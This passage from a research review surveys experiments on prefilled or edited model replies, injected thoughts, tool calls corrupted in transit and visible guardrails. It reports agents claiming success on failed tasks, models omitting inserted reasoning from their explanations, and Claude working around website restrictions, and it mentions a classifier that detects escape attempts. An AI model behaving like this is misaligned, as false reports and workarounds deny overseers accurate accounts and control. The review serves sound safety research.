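Engineers can also address the cause of the problem by using more precise number formats or software whose results do not depend on how it groups requests. DeepSeek's model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the sampling and training programs may pick different ones. DeepSeek therefore stores the sampler's choice and enforces it in training, which it found crucial for stability.

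DeepSeek also drops answers from training when the sampler's probabilities have moved too far from the current policy's, but only if those answers have a negative advantage. *CARM* (2026) tested that restriction on the model Qwen3.5-9B. The model scored 75.6% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition when all badly mismatched answers were dropped, and 60.3% when only those with a negative advantage were. On a programming test, the scores were 50.6% and 42.2%. However, *CARM* used its own measure of mismatch, so DeepSeek's rule might do better with the measure it was designed for.

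Researchers disagree about how the mismatch changes during training. *On the Origin and Evolution* treats the numerical part as roughly constant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes a failure that develops with the model and the noise in its gradients. Its remedy adjusts the learning rate when answers suddenly grow longer, without changing the probabilities. This kept training stable, reduced the mismatch and reached a higher peak than standard importance sampling. Both accounts could be right if a constant rounding error does more damage as the policy changes. Either way, wrong probabilities are not the root cause of every collapse that coincides with a growing mismatch.

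### Words placed in the model's reply

A model that reads an edited version of its own reply could in principle detect the edit. The activations (internal signals) it computed while reading the earlier text are still available and may contain some information about what it was about to write.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested how models respond when their output is altered. The model read a sentence and had to reply with the word that came to mind, but the experimenter forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

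Lindsey then added an activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model disowned the word less often with the matching pattern than with no pattern or a pattern for another word. The effect was clearest when the pattern was added at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Adding the pattern only after the forced word, while the model read the question, had no such effect.

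So the model's answer depends on its earlier activations as well as on the visible text. It is less certain that the model recalls a plan, because the added pattern could also change a fresh estimate of how likely the word was. Lindsey used only a few prompt wordings, and inserting a random word is a much cruder edit than most filters make.

In a related experiment without a forced word, Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

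Most replication attempts concern this second experiment, and their results conflict. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, also got 20% with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. In *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, that much larger model succeeded in none of 400 trials. *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open-weight models, attributes the shift toward "yes" to how confident the model already was in its yes-or-no answer, which would make the apparent detection a side effect.

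*Latent Introspection* found the opposite problem in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose output denied the injection although its internal signals reflected it. Accurate background information in the prompt raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. The forced-word result is somewhat less vulnerable to such side effects because the pattern had to match the word.

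In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open-weight models Lindsey's question about intention. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the altered replies.

### Noticing an edit and resisting it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used longer and more natural edits in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as whether to prefer indie or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one side into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation.

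When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9 to 35% of the edits that opposed its preference, depending on the edits' location, and never flagged unaltered text. With the strongest prompting tested, it recognized 95% of the edits to its reasoning. But warning a model in advance also produced false alarms.

Whether a model reverted to its original preference was largely unrelated to whether it noticed the edit, with a correlation of only 0.08 across models. When the edit was at the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but went along with it in 28% of cases, and returned to its own view without flagging it in 12%. When the edit was in an earlier turn, the rates were 4% for flagging it but going along and 28% for returning without flagging. A model can therefore move back toward its usual behavior, which limits how much the edit's effects compound, without identifying the text as foreign.

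The models relied heavily on surface cues to detect text that was not their own. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but resisted it about as often as before. In transcripts of programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own when it was successful. A testing tool had left hidden formatting tags in one set of transcripts, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the text was not its own.

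Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models about them. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Newer models may notice more replacements.

Results are similar for edits to a model's reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models detected changes with only very modest accuracy, and were about as good at spotting them in other models' reasoning as in their own. This fits better with models noticing inconsistencies in the text than with models remembering what they wrote.

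Editing a model's reasoning can change its answer even when the model's explanation doesn't mention the edited step. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), hints inserted into the reasoning of three models reliably changed their answers across 45,000 samples. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models left out the inserted reasoning in more than 90% of the cases with extreme hints.

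Nearly all these experiments ask the model a question, which is itself a hint that its output may have been altered. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) avoids this by altering the model's answer and recording whether the model reacts unprompted. This setup is closer to how a silent filter would work in practice.

### Tool calls that change on the way

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 47,828 commands that coding agents issued as tool calls on Windows during 261 real working sessions. Each command passes through several programs before it runs, and any of them can alter it, so they act as an unintended filter. For example, a command containing `console.log("test")` may arrive with `console.log(test)` instead.

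Yang and colleagues replayed the commands without running them and found that 1,199, or 2.5%, would have changed. The risk is concentrated in commands with code, special characters or long text. Of those sent through the Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 12% changed. The most common fault merged pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of these cases the wrong command ran without any reported error. Another agent's launcher ran 30 of 31 multi-line commands as an empty program, in effect dropping them. On Linux, commands passed directly to the shell as an argument arrived intact.

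The agents often misidentified the cause of an error. In one test, 13 models each wrote a correct command to run a program's tests, and the path corrupted it. The error message referred to the model's own text, so the models revised commands that were already correct. In the working sessions, the path caused 306 commands to fail with such an error. The agents recovered 162 by retrying, gave up on 30 after retries and never retried the other 114.

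This is a credit error, but the agent makes it while reading its transcript, with no change to the model's parameters. Two people labeled 102 failures, using execution evidence to settle a few cases, and attributed 56 to the path. A language model that judged the same transcripts also made the credit error, attributing 97 of the failures to the agent. Training on such transcripts would assign the reward for a broken command to the correct command the agent had written. As with a robot's filter, that pairing would be wrong only once someone repaired the path.

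When no error appeared, models often reported success on tasks that had failed. In another test, 13 models had to save a change with a message containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with a claim of success. On a wider set of tasks designed to trigger the faults, four older models reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed.

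The usual pattern was an immediate failure followed by repeated attempts, with little sign of errors that grew gradually. On tasks with three to seven dependent calls, one way of starting PowerShell altered calls in 524 runs, and in 483 of those the first call was affected. Across all the tests in which Yang and colleagues compared the faulty path with a repaired one, a completed task took 2.4 times as many tokens on the faulty path.

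Classical anti-windup suggests telling the agent what was executed. Yang and colleagues tried this by adding both the sent and the received command to the tool's reply, but it made no significant difference for the two Qwen2.5 models they tested. Repairing the command's path to PowerShell, by starting PowerShell a different way, did make a significant difference. Three models together solved 74 of 405 tasks, up from 35.

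A controller with back-calculation uses a fixed rule to correct for the difference between its commanded and actual output. These models had to find wording that would come through unaltered, and there is no evidence that their training prepared them to do so. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so a current model might make better use of the same information.

Information may also fail to help because the agent has no suitable way to act on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined tools that return wrong results without reporting an error, which alters the agent's observations instead of its actions. A warning lowered the agents' stated confidence, and many mentioned it, but 70.1% of their answers after a warning were still wrong. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, ranging from 0 to 59% across models. Allowing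 that answer without a warning had no effect.

### Blocks that the model can see

Other guardrails block a tool call openly. "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Incidents in which a model works around a restriction are not evidence about silent filters. To work around a restriction, a model needs some sign that it exists, and a silent filter gives none. An agent whose call is changed without notice has no reason to look for another route, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues, many agents reported success. These incidents also don't show whether a filter in training taught the model to behave this way.

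Some visible blocks give the model no chance to try a workaround. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
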